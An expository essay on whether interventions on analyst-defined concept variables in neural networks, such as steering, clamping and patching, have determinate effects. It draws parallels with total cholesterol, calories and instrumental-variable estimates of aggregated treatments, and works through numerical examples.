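# Are interventions on learned concepts well defined when the analyst chooses the variables?

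## What it means to set a concept inside a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. One of its main tools is intervention, in which a researcher changes something inside the network while it runs and observes how the output changes. Often the researcher wants to change a concept, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the position of a name in it, and takes the result as evidence of how the network uses that concept. The network computes long lists of numbers with no predefined variable for the concept, so the researcher chooses which function of those numbers represents it. Many different lists can give that function the same value, so an instruction such as "set the sentiment to positive" may cover many edits with different effects.

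### Activations and causal models

A neural network is made of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position, where a position is a place in the input, such as one word of a text. Below, h stands for an activation, and h1, h2 and so on stand for the individual numbers in it.

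A structural causal model describes a system by a set of variables and an equation for each one, which gives its value as a function of other variables and of random influences from outside the system. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. B1 and B2 indicate whether each bulb is on, and E3 indicates whether light comes from elsewhere. The room is light if at least one of these sources is on, so its equation is L = OR(B1, B2, E3). Each source is on with probability one half, independently of the others.

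The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for an intervention on such a model. The operation replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all other equations unchanged. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this deletes the arrows that point into X, an operation Pearl uses throughout *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that setting a variable differs from observing it. An observer who sees that the room is dark can infer that both bulbs are off. But do(L = 0) forces the room to be dark regardless of its usual causes, so each bulb is still on with probability one half.

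A neural network fits this scheme well. Its activations are the variables and its layers are the equations, and a researcher can overwrite any activation with any values and let the later layers compute from there. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or manipulate the micro-level (the most fine-grained description of the system) this precisely.

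### The assumption that the method does not matter

The notation do(B1 = 0) specifies that B1 is set to 0, but not how. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that someone could do this by flipping the switch or by removing the bulb. Both have the same effect on the light in the room, and causal analysis normally assumes that the method doesn't matter.

Epidemiologists have studied this assumption under names such as "consistency". Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, state it as the requirement that an exposure has the same effect on a person however the exposure came about. They illustrate its failure with an imaginary trial that assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week and counts who loses at least five pounds. Part of the local bike path is flat and part is hilly. Some participants would lose the weight only on the flat, where they ride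 fast, and others only on the hills, where they have to work. For these people, "cycling 30 miles a week" has no single effect until somebody specifies the terrain, and the trial's average effect depends on the mix of terrain the participants rode.

The assumption allows versions of an exposure to differ, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains, provided that the difference does not meaningfully change the outcome. If it does, a study ends up comparing what *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* calls "different treatments under the same label". Schwartz and colleagues' remedy is to define flat and hilly rides as two treatments. A narrower definition makes the effect more stable but less informative about cycling in general.

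### Reading a concept and changing it

A concept variable is a function of activations that the analyst defines. In the simplest case, the analyst picks a direction, given by a vector w, and computes c = w·h, the sum of the numbers in the activation h weighted by the numbers in w. Some concepts need more than one number, so the analyst uses a subspace, meaning the activation's coordinates along several directions. Researchers often find these directions with a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict the concept from activations. Geiger and colleagues show that such a probe yields a full set of new coordinates for an activation of d numbers. The probe's prediction depends only on the coordinates along k of the new axes, and the remaining d − k axes are at right angles to those k.

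A sparse autoencoder looks for candidate concepts without labels. It consists of an encoder, which turns the activation into a much longer list of feature values, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an activation. Training minimises the sum of two terms over many inputs:

‖decode(encode(h)) − h‖ + λ‖encode(h)‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total size of the feature values, which keeps most features at or near zero on any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then name a feature after inspecting the inputs on which it is active. Geiger and colleagues note that the reconstruction is never perfect in practice, so the features describe the activation only approximately. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that several sparse decompositions can do about equally well on the training objective,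 so the features also need not be the only good description.

Researchers change a concept variable mainly by steering, clamping or patching. Steering changes the activation h to h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and α sets the strength. Clamping fixes the concept variable at a stated value; with a sparse autoencoder, the researcher overwrites one feature value and decodes the altered list of feature values. Patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces all or part of the activation with the corresponding values from another input. Clamping and patching fix the variable's final value, whereas steering fixes only the shift in the activation, so the same steering vector can produce different values of c on two inputs.

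Current work combines these operations freely. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) edits models that handle both images and text, and writes the edits in Pearl's notation. The model answers the same question about an image of a source concept and an image of a target concept. The edit then copies the target's component along a whole set of concept directions into the source run. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses three variants of a concept swap on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts. One removes the old concept's component, one adds the new concept's direction, and one does both. All three could be described as "changing the concept", but they leave the activation in different states.

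### One value, many states

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h1 and h2, and the concept variable is their sum, c = h1 + h2. The activation is (0, 0), and the analyst wants do(c = 2). The states (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) are all realisations of c = 2, meaning micro-level states that give the coarser, macro-level variable the stated value. The table shows two possible outputs for each state.

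| Realisation of c = 2 | Steering that produces it | Output h1 − h2 | Output 3(h1 + h2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 × (1, 0) | 2 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 2 × (0, 1) | −2 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 × (1, 1) | 0 | 6 |

Every state (1 + t, 1 − t) also has the sum 2. In these states the output h1 − h2 equals 2t, so it can take any value when c is set to 2, while the output 3(h1 + h2) is always 6. An effect is determinate if it is the same for every permitted realisation of the intervention. The effect of do(c = 2) is therefore determinate for 3(h1 + h2) and indeterminate for h1 − h2. In the second case, setting c is an ambiguous manipulation, because the output depends on the individual values of h1 and h2, which the value of c does not fix. Total cholesterol is a real example, since it adds up two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects on heart disease.

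Beckers and Halpern (2018) warn in *Abstracting Causal Models* against merging X, Y and Z into their sum if settings with equal sums lead to different outcomes. For linear systems, Rubenstein and colleagues prove a condition under which merging is safe. If one group of variables affects a second group and the analyst replaces each group with its average, the two averages form a consistent causal model when every variable in the first group has the same total effect on the second. The output 3(h1 + h2) meets this condition because both units have weight 3, but h1 − h2 does not, because its weights are 1 and −1.

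Whether setting a concept has a determinate effect depends on what the researcher measures as well as on the concept. If the concept is the sum h1 + h2, and h1 feeds one output and h2 feeds another, each with weight 1, then the average of the two outputs depends only on that sum. Either output alone still depends on how the sum is split between h1 and h2.

Fixing one linear concept in an activation of d numbers leaves d − 1 dimensions free. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has activations of 4,096 numbers in its main stream, so 4,095 dimensions stay free, compared with one in the two-unit case. Fixing c determines a linear output y = g·h only if g is parallel to w. Otherwise, some change to the activation alters y without altering c. A researcher who adds a steering vector also chooses what happens in all the free dimensions, usually without mentioning it. In the two-unit case,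 a researcher who reports only that steering raised c to 2 has left out the choice that decided the sign of h1 − h2.

A realisation rule removes the ambiguity by specifying which realisation an intervention produces, or the probability of each. One natural rule is to change the activation along w and leave every coordinate at right angles to w unchanged. In the example, it selects (1, 1). This rule rests on a convention, though, because right angles depend on the scale of the units. If the network had stored h2 at double size and the next layer had halved it, the same rule would have selected the equivalent of (1.6, 0.4), and h1 − h2 would have been 1.2 instead of 0.

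Edits that fit the same description, "replace concept A with concept B", can have very different effects depending on the direction chosen. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing the direction for concept edits on Llama 3.1 8B. The edits scored 0.56 for success with the paper's own method, 0.35 with a direction from a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) and 0.16 with a direction from averaged inputs. They also spoiled 21, 19 and 6 per cent, respectively, of the model's previously correct answers about a third concept, which the edits should have left alone. These figures do not isolate the effect of the free dimensions, since the methods also locate the concept differently.

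### When two levels of description agree

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one under which matching interventions give matching results. In interpretability the detailed model, L, is the network, and the simpler model, H, is a hypothesis about the algorithm that the network carries out. The analyst supplies an alignment map τ, which translates states of the network into states of H, and a map ω, which translates interventions. Beckers and Halpern explain the consistency condition, which comes from Rubenstein and colleagues, as two routes that must end at the same place. One route intervenes on the network and then translates the resulting state. The other translates the intervention first and then carries it out in the simpler model. For every permitted intervention i,

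τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

where L(i) is the state that the network reaches under i, and H(ω(i)) is the state that the simpler model reaches under the translated intervention. If the models contain random influences, both sides are probability distributions. Despite the shared word, the epidemiologists' consistency is a different condition, which concerns several ways of giving one treatment.

When the output is 3(h1 + h2), the simple model Y = 3C satisfies the formula. When the output is h1 − h2 and all edits are allowed, no simple model with C as the cause can satisfy it. Setting the units to (2, 0) and setting them to (0, 2) both translate into do(C = 2), but the left side of the formula gives Y = 2 for the first setting and Y = −2 for the second. The right side can match only one of these values.

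The analyst can restore agreement by forbidding some edits. If the only permitted interventions set both units to the same number, do(C = 2) always means (1, 1), and Y is always 0. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their own examples of exact agreement would fail with larger sets of interventions. Beckers and Halpern think this gives the analyst too much freedom. They show that two unrelated models can count as exact transformations of each other if each has only one possible background condition and the only intervention allowed on either is doing nothing. Their stricter definitions require agreement under every distribution of background conditions and let τ alone determine which interventions correspond. A claim that a network implements some algorithm therefore means little unless the analyst specifies the set of interventions for which the agreement holds.

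Researchers usually test the condition by patching, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by first computing S, the sum of the first two. On the input 4, 5, 1, it answers 10. The researcher also runs it on 1, 2, 6, where S is 3, and copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds S from that run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 3 + 1 = 4. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often a patched network gives the output that the simpler model predicts. The test samples only realisations produced by other inputs, so a high IIA doesn't show what other realisations of S = 3 would do.

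### Specified, determinate, used

An edit to an activation is always exactly specified, because the researcher knows every number before and after, and anyone with the same network can repeat the edit. Describing it as an edit to a concept c is less specific, because "c is now 2" fits many edits besides the one the researcher made.

An experiment that moves the two units to (2, 0) and records h1 − h2 = 2 correctly measures the effect of that edit. It supports the claim "setting c to 2 makes the output 2" only if the other permitted ways of setting c to 2 also give 2. Here they do not, so the effect of setting c to 2 is not determinate.

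Even when an intervention has a determinate effect, the model may not use the variable. Joshi and colleagues emphasise that a probe can read a concept from an activation even if no later computation depends on that concept. Successful steering shows more than a probe does, because it changes the model's behaviour, but it may combine several concepts or work by a route that the model does not normally take. Geiger and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which steering changes a component that has the same value for every input and so pushes the activation outside its natural distribution, the range that ordinary inputs produce. This can reliably change the output, but patching in the component's value from another input never changes anything, because the value is the same. The component therefore cannot explain why the model treats one input differently from another.

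Patching part of an activation reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Distributed alignment search trains directions so that patching along them has the predicted effect, and in the language model GPT-2 it can find an edit that works through an otherwise unused pathway.

Published claims often conflate these matters. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the reported method supports. They inferred a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use out of habit, so the figure measures loose wording more directly than mistaken belief.

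## Total cholesterol: one target value, two opposite effects

Doctors once regarded total blood cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease. The total includes low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol. Rubenstein and colleagues recount that researchers tested its effect by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that a higher total reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. A diet can raise the total by raising either LDL or HDL, so experiments that all "raised total cholesterol" could have raised different kinds.

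The philosophers Spirtes and Scheines, who introduced the term "ambiguous manipulation", use a simplified version of this case in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). They invented the probabilities, so a reader can calculate exactly what each kind of evidence would show.

### Setting the total to medium

In the example, HDL and LDL are each either low or high, independently of each other. HDL is high in 20 per cent of people and LDL in 40 per cent. HDL tends to prevent heart disease and LDL tends to cause it. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, medium if only one is high, and high if both are high.

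| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | .48 | .4 |
| High | Low | Medium | .12 | .1 |
| Low | High | Medium | .32 | .8 |
| High | High | High | .08 | .3 |

The instruction do(total = medium) has two realisations. Raising HDL and keeping LDL low gives a risk of .1, and doing the reverse gives .8. Without any intervention, the rate of heart disease in the population is

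.48 × .4 + .12 × .1 + .32 × .8 + .08 × .3 = .484

Setting everyone's total to medium could therefore cut the rate to about a fifth of its present level or raise it by two thirds.

The effect of setting total cholesterol to medium can't be determined from data on people who already have a medium total. They make up .44 of the population, and their risk is (.12 × .1 + .32 × .8) / .44, or about .61. This averages the 73 per cent who have high LDL and a risk of .8 with the 27 per cent who have high HDL and a risk of .1. An intervention would produce a risk of .61 only if it happened to raise LDL in 73 per cent of people and HDL in the rest. The usual reason to distrust such observed risks is confounding, where some other factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Statisticians can often correct for confounding, but no correction could recover the effect of a medium total, because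 a medium total has no single effect.

In this example, only the medium total is ambiguous. A low total and a high total can each come from only one combination, so setting the total to low always gives .4 and setting it to high always gives .3. Real cholesterol levels vary continuously, and almost any total can come from many combinations.

An analyst cannot change total cholesterol and leave all its parts alone. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023), which also counts very low-density lipoprotein (VLDL) cholesterol as a part, adds a rule to the causal model that the parts must sum to the total. If every part still follows its own equation, an intervention that raises the total has no solution. The analyst has to choose at least one part to release from its equation, because the target value does not determine which one.

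### Four ways to answer

Spirtes and Scheines consider what a researcher should say when asked how medium total cholesterol affects heart disease. If the researcher knows nothing more, the most informative answer is that the risk will be either .1 or .8.

A researcher could also put a prior probability on each realisation and report the average. If q is the probability that the intervention works by raising HDL, the expected risk is .8 − .7q. If both realisations are equally likely, the expected risk is .45, slightly below the population rate of .484, so a medium total looks mildly beneficial. If q instead matches the mix among people who already have a medium total, the expected risk is .61, and a medium total looks harmful. It looks beneficial only when q is above about .45, and q for a new drug or diet can't be estimated from data on totals alone.

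Both replies require the researcher to know that HDL and LDL exist. Spirtes and Scheines think it quite plausible that someone who manipulates total cholesterol would not know this. The answer "can't tell" is less informative but correct.

They consider it misleading to answer with a single number, such as .1, without indicating that other numbers are possible, because an actual manipulation to the same target might lead to a completely different result. A randomised trial produces this kind of answer. Suppose a coin toss assigns half the participants to a drug that brings total cholesterol to medium by raising HDL and keeping LDL low. About 10 per cent of the treated group develop heart disease, compared with 48 per cent of the untreated group. The coin toss makes the groups comparable, so the trial correctly measures the drug's effect. An equally careful trial of a drug that reaches the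 same total by raising LDL instead finds that 80 per cent of the treated group develop heart disease.

The researchers could not tell from either trial's data that the result depended on how the drug changed total cholesterol. Repeating a trial with the same drug would give the same result, and pooling two trials of equal size would give 45 per cent, a rate that neither drug causes. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that hidden structure of this kind may explain why other researchers cannot replicate some experiments in psychology and medicine, and why some observational and experimental studies disagree. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) notes that, in epidemiologists' terms, such an effect violates the assumption that variations in a treatment are irrelevant.

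Every method of changing total cholesterol changes one of its parts, so someone who believes that a higher total always raises the risk can't dismiss the HDL trial by saying that the drug did not really intervene on the total because it also changed HDL. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, prove a general result about this kind of defence. If the model's own definition of an intervention decides which real actions count as one, then every model that fits the data from the undisturbed system passes every experimental test. An experiment can refute the model only if the researcher specifies in some other way which actions count. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) makes the set of permitted actions part of the model. For instance, if the only permitted actions are a few diets with similar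 effects on LDL and HDL, replacing the two with their total causes less error than if any diet is allowed.

### What "leave everything else alone" means

A natural repair is to change the total and hold everything else fixed. But Spirtes points out in a later paper, *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, that whether an action changes only one variable depends on which other variables are in the model. For example, a treatment might raise the total by 20 in a person with 50 units of HDL and 130 of LDL. If the model contains the total and LDL, holding LDL fixed means that HDL rises to 70, whereas if it contains the total and HDL, holding HDL fixed means that LDL rises to 150.

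The model could also contain the total and the difference between the two kinds of cholesterol. Holding the difference fixed then means HDL rises to 60 and LDL to 140. The same rule selected the state (1, 1) in the two-unit network.

Spirtes doubts that it helps to call HDL and LDL real properties and their difference an artificial one. He accepts that intuition for two particles in separate places, because an action on one particle is local in an ordinary physical sense. But in biology, psychology and economics, the relevant properties occupy the same region, and people rarely know in advance which variable an action manipulates. One drug might lower LDL alone, and he would not be surprised if another changed the total but not the difference. He concludes that the problem affects randomised experiments as well as observational studies, because it lies in the concept of manipulation.

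### When only the total matters

Spirtes and Scheines change one part of the example to show that an ambiguous description can still have a determinate effect. Heart disease now depends only on total cholesterol, with a risk of .1 when the total is low, .3 when it is medium and .8 when it is high. HDL is no longer protective, and raising either component from low to high increases the risk by the same amount. There are still two ways to set the total to medium, but both give a risk of .3, so the effect on heart disease is determinate.

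The example also includes two other illnesses. Disease 1 depends on HDL, with a probability of .9 if HDL is high and .2 if it is low. Disease 2 depends on LDL, with a probability of .8 if LDL is high and .3 if it is low. Raising the total to medium through HDL gives a .9 probability of Disease 1, while raising it through LDL gives .2. Setting the total to medium therefore has a determinate effect on heart disease but an indeterminate effect on Disease 1. A doctor could safely treat the total as a cause when considering only heart disease, but not when side effects also matter.

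### The clash with Faithfulness

Researchers often have no experiments and try to infer causes from statistical associations in their data. They represent the causes by a graph of arrows between variables and usually make two assumptions about it. The Markov assumption holds that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects. The Faithfulness assumption holds that the data contain no independences other than those the graph implies under the Markov assumption. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) explains that, under both assumptions, two independent variables neither cause each other nor share a cause.

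Without the Faithfulness assumption, a researcher could never rule out extra arrows whose effects cancel. If A affects C by two routes, one positive and one negative, the effects might cancel exactly and make A and C appear unrelated. The standard defence of the assumption is that exact cancellation requires a coincidence among the strengths of the arrows, which has probability zero if those strengths can take any value in a continuous range.

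In the determinate version of the cholesterol example, the risk of heart disease is .3 with high HDL alone and .3 with high LDL alone. Among people with a medium total, knowing which of the two is high therefore does not help predict heart disease, even though HDL and LDL each have an arrow to it. The arrows do not imply this independence, which holds only because the two risks are equal. Faithfulness excludes such matches, and so, as Spirtes and Scheines observe, it implies that the total's effect on heart disease is not determinate. The assumption is meant to help researchers find causes, but it would rule out every case in which a total with several realisations acts as a well-defined cause. Spirtes and Scheines therefore use a modified version that allows this kind of match.

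How improbable the match is depends on why the two risks are equal. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis et al., 2026) contrasts accidental cancellations with equalities that have a structural reason. If one variable has no effect on another, that is also an exact equality, since the strength of the arrow is zero, but it is plausible because many mechanisms are separate. Likewise, equal risks would not be a coincidence if the body responded to both kinds of cholesterol through one mechanism. The same applies to the network output 3(h1 + h2) if there is a reason for the next layer to give both units the same weight.

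Exact equality also matters less in practice than in theory. Soares and colleagues stress that no finite sample can distinguish exact independence from a very weak dependence. If the two risks were .29 and .31, Faithfulness would hold and the effect would be formally indeterminate, but few doctors would care which realisation occurred.

Defined variables cause another problem if a researcher measures the parts as well as the total. LDL can be calculated from the total and HDL, so once those two are known, LDL adds no information about heart disease, even though it is a direct cause. The arrows do not imply this independence either. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a similar three-variable case and notes that the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring graphs from data, is unreliable when one variable is an exact function of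 another. Spirtes and Scheines avoid this problem in their example by assuming that researchers measure only the total and the three diseases.

### Which causal conclusions survive

Those four measurements give twelve questions of the form "what does setting this variable do to that one?" Spirtes and Scheines list the answers that a researcher could reliably infer from a large enough sample, allowing for hidden common causes. They do this first assuming that no manipulation is ambiguous, and then without that assumption.

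| Effect of setting | Opposite effects, no ambiguity assumed | Opposite effects, ambiguity allowed | Only total matters, no ambiguity assumed | Only total matters, ambiguity allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total on Disease 1 or 2 | None | Can't tell | None | Can't tell |
| Total on heart disease | Can't tell | Can't tell | Observed risk at that total | Observed risk at that total |
| Heart disease on Disease 1 or 2 | None | Can't tell | None | None |
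| Heart disease on total | Can't tell | Can't tell | None | None |
| Disease 1 on Disease 2, or the reverse | None | None | None | None |
| Disease 1 or 2 on total or heart disease | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |

When HDL and LDL have opposite effects, allowing for ambiguity changes four of the twelve answers from "none" to "can't tell". For example, a drug that sets the total to medium by raising HDL increases the probability of Disease 1 to .9, from .34 in the population. The standard method concludes, wrongly for this drug, that setting the total has no effect on Disease 1. It does so because Disease 1 and Disease 2 are both related to the total in the data but not to each other. If the total caused Disease 1, the two diseases would normally be related.

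The effects of heart disease on Diseases 1 and 2 also become uncertain, even though heart disease is not a total of other variables. Heart disease has the same pattern of associations with the two diseases as total cholesterol does, so a researcher who does not know which variables are totals has to be equally careful about the effects of heart disease and total cholesterol.

When only the total matters, just two answers change, and the useful one still holds, which is that setting the total gives the heart disease risk already observed at that total. The data can support this without measurements of HDL or LDL, because Disease 1 is an indirect sign of high HDL. Among people with a medium total, if HDL and LDL have opposite effects, the risk of heart disease is about .36 for those with Disease 1 and .77 for those without it, so the total leaves out something relevant. If only the total matters,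 the risk is .3 in both groups.

In both of these examples, existing methods remain reliable if the researcher slightly weakens their conclusions according to some simple rules. But if Diseases 1 and 2 are related and become independent once a further measured variable is taken into account, no simple reinterpretation is both reliable and able to detect when the total has a determinate effect. In every such case Spirtes and Scheines had examined, the data contained a sign of this problem, so a modified method could check for it and return "can't tell". They had no general account of when such a sign appears. They also left open whether any practical method could be both correct and informative without assuming that manipulations are unambiguous, and how much computation and data it would need.

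### How well real cholesterol fits

Later research supports the example's claim about LDL, but gives much less support to its claim about HDL. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* reports that genetic studies and trials of several classes of drug have established that LDL cholesterol causes coronary heart disease. People with more HDL cholesterol have less heart disease, but *HDL and cardiovascular disease* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that attempts to reduce the risk by simply raising HDL cholesterol have failed.

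The drug dalcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 30 per cent without affecting LDL, which allowed an unusually clean test of HDL's effect. *The Role of Emerging Risk Factors in Cardiovascular Outcomes* describes a trial with 15,871 patients in which the drug made no difference to cardiovascular events over 2.6 years. Genetic studies, which compare people who inherited variants that raise a substance with people who did not, give similar results and work somewhat like natural experiments. *CANHEART* cites one in which a standard rise in HDL cholesterol multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 0.93, which is statistically compatible with no effect. The estimate from ordinary observational data had been 0.62. The same rise in LDL cholesterol multiplied the odds by 2.13 in the genetic study.

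The two components therefore probably do not have the opposite effects that the example and much of the literature on causal models assume. The total is still ambiguous if one component is harmful and the other has no effect. If we removed HDL's effect from the invented figures, a medium total would give a risk of .4 or .8, depending on how that total is reached.

HDL cholesterol may itself be too coarse a variable. Lan and Watts (2025), in *Quo Vadis after AEGIS*, review genetic studies that link more cholesterol in large HDL particles to a higher risk and more in medium-sized ones to a lower risk. If those links are causal, "raise HDL cholesterol" is also an ambiguous manipulation, and the HDL-raising drugs that failed may have raised the wrong kind. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL and lowered LDL, yet *High-Density Lipoprotein* reports that deaths increased. One possible reason, according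 to *HDL/ApoA-1 infusion and ApoA-1 gene therapy in atherosclerosis*, is that it also raised blood pressure. That side effect is separate from cholesterol, so dividing total cholesterol more finely would not solve the problem.

Doctors now set goals for narrower quantities than total cholesterol. The American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026) reports that the new US guideline's goals for high-risk patients are LDL cholesterol below 70 milligrams per decilitre and non-HDL cholesterol below 100. Non-HDL cholesterol is still a sum of several parts, but it excludes HDL, whose level has shown no reliable effect.

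## Calories, body weight and schooling: saying which parts of a total change

Researchers often cannot divide a total into its parts, as doctors did with cholesterol, because nobody measured the parts. They can instead keep the total and give a realisation rule, which states which parts change, and by how much, when the total changes. The total's effect then depends on this rule as well as on the system under study.

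Calories are a typical total. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, imagine a study of how restaurant dishes affect customers' body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The data give the grams of carbohydrate (C), fat (F) and protein (P) in each dish, and a food scientist proposes to replace all three with calories:

Z = 4C + 9F + 4P

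A cook can add 90 calories to a dish by adding 10 grams of fat or 22.5 grams of carbohydrate. Adding 20 grams of fat and removing 22.5 grams of carbohydrate also adds 90 calories.

### A rule for the parts

*Lost in Aggregation* works out the consequences for linear systems. The total is a weighted sum of k parts that the researcher does not observe:

A = α1A1 + α2A2 + … + αkAk

Each extra unit of part Aj changes the outcome by βj. For calories, the weights α are 4, 9 and 4, and each β is the effect on BMI of one extra gram of a nutrient. As with cholesterol, the total can change only when its parts change.

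Any claim about the effect of A therefore presupposes a probability distribution over the parts for each value of the total. The paper calls this distribution, which is a realisation rule, the aggregate-constrained component intervention distribution (ACID). Someone who says that 100 extra calories a day raise BMI by a certain amount has assumed such a rule, usually without stating it.

For the effect to have its usual meaning, the rule must meet three conditions:

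- Surgicality: the intervention sets the parts independently of whatever normally influences them.
- Aggregation rule: every combination of parts that the intervention produces adds up to the stated total.
- Value independence: raising the total by one unit has the same average effect from any starting value.

If interventions did not have to be surgical, a researcher could "set" the total by waiting for cases where it happens to have the right value, and then mistake confounding for an effect.

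Value independence can fail even when every part has a constant effect. In one of the paper's examples, two parts have effects of 2 and 3. The first normally varies evenly between −2 and 2, and the second between −1 and 1. Suppose the rule copies the mix of parts that normally occurs at each total. Raising the total from −2 to −1, near the bottom of its range, then raises the outcome by 2.5, because each part provides half the increase. Raising it from −0.9 to 0.1, in the middle of the range, raises the outcome by only 2, because the second part's average stays at 0 and the first part provides the whole increase.

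In the simplest valid rules, the average of part j changes by a fixed amount dj whenever the total rises by one unit. The changes must still add up, so α1d1 + … + αkdk = 1, and the total's effect is

β1d1 + β2d2 + … + βkdk

Suppose there are two parts with α = (1, 1) and β = (2, −1), so the first part raises the outcome and the second lowers it.

| How the total rises by 1 | Effect on the outcome |
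|---|---|
| Part 1 rises by 1 | 2 |
| Part 2 rises by 1 | −1 |
| Both parts rise by 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Part 1 rises by 2 and part 2 falls by 1 | 5 |

If part 1 rises by d and part 2 by 1 − d, the effect is 3d − 1. It is zero when part 1 provides a third of the increase, and it can take any value unless the researcher limits d.

Only the average changes enter the formula, so two rules can have the same average effect but very different effects on individuals. If a policy raises both parts by 0.5 in everyone, everyone's outcome rises by 0.5. If a coin toss decides which part rises by 1, half the people gain 2 and the other half lose 1, which also averages 0.5. Stating a rule therefore gives the average effect a definite value but does not necessarily make the effect determinate.

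One possible rule, the "natural" rule, sets the parts to the mix that normally occurs at each total. VanderWeele and Hernán considered a version of it in 2013. If the two parts vary independently and part 1 has four times the variance of part 2, part 1 accounts for 80 per cent of a typical increase in the total, and the effect is 1.4. As with medium cholesterol, this figure holds only for policies that change the parts in those proportions.

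### What an instrument measures

Researchers who can't run an experiment on schooling or diet often look for an instrument, a variable that shifts the treatment, shares no cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Angrist and Krueger (1991) used quarter of birth to estimate the effect of schooling on wages. Others have used restaurant prices to estimate the effect of calories on BMI, and genetic variants to estimate the effect of BMI on heart disease.

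The estimate is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the treatment. If the instrument changes part j by δj, the estimate is

(β1δ1 + … + βkδk) / (α1δ1 + … + αkδk)

In the two-part example, an instrument that raises the parts in the ratio 3 to 1 gives an estimate of (2 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (3 + 1) = 1.25. An instrument that raises them in the ratio 1 to 3 gives −0.25. Both instruments affect the outcome only through the parts, and larger samples would not remove the difference between the two estimates. Each estimate correctly measures the effect of raising the total the way its instrument does.

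*Lost in Aggregation* identifies two conditions under which the estimate also gives the effect of the intervention the researcher has in mind. One is proportional aggregation, where each part's effect is the same multiple of its weight in the total, so βj = ταj for every part. The estimate and the effect then both equal τ, whichever parts change. For calories, a gram of fat would have to change BMI 2.25 times as much as a gram of carbohydrate or protein. For schooling, extra time in kindergarten would have to raise later wages as much as the same extra time in high school. *Lost in Aggregation* describes this as a very strong assumption, since it makes the differences between the parts irrelevant.

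The other condition, an instrument-tuned intervention, requires the intervention to change the parts in the same proportions as the instrument does. If it does, the estimate is correct whatever effects the parts have. But matching those proportions would take either an extraordinary coincidence or detailed knowledge of how the instrument affects parts that nobody has measured. A tax on sugary drinks, for example, mainly reduces carbohydrate, whereas higher restaurant prices probably reduce all three nutrients.

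With two parts, the estimate is correct only if one of these conditions holds. With more parts, it can also be correct because the errors cancel. If sj is the change in part j when the instrument raises the total by one unit, the estimate is correct exactly when the products (βj − ταj)(dj − sj) sum to zero, where τ can be any number.

The paper's abstract calls both conditions contrived. That seems too harsh for an instrument-tuned intervention if the policy works the same way as the instrument. Quarter of birth affects schooling because pupils born early in the year reach the legal leaving age after less time in school. If quarter of birth changes only the last part of schooling, the estimate reduces to the effect of that part. It could then be a good guide to the effect of raising the leaving age, but it would give no information about the effect of adding a year of kindergarten.

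A researcher cannot tell which situation they are in from data on the total alone. In a linear system with normally distributed errors, a total with unequal parts produces the same data as an ordinary treatment whose instrument also affects the outcome directly. Researchers with several instruments often use the Sargan test, which checks whether the instruments give the same estimate. The test could detect the conflict between 1.25 and −0.25, but two instruments that both raise the parts in the ratio 3 to 1 would pass, even though the parts have opposite effects. The test also needs strong instruments. In simulations with 1,000 observations, it had practically no power when both instruments were weak.

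### How much to restrict the changes

A researcher who wants a determinate effect, and not just a defined average, has to limit the permitted changes. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves how strict the limits must be in a linear system. The coarse variable is the mean of some quantity over a geographic zone, such as a census tract. Unit i in the zone has weight wi, and one more unit of the quantity there changes that unit's own outcome by βi. A change to the zone is a list s of changes to its units, and the permitted changes include all sums and multiples of one another. Changing the zone mean has a determinate effect on the mean outcome if and only if there is a single number b for which

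w1β1s1 + … + wnβnsn = b(w1s1 + … + wnsn)

for every permitted change s. The effect is then b.

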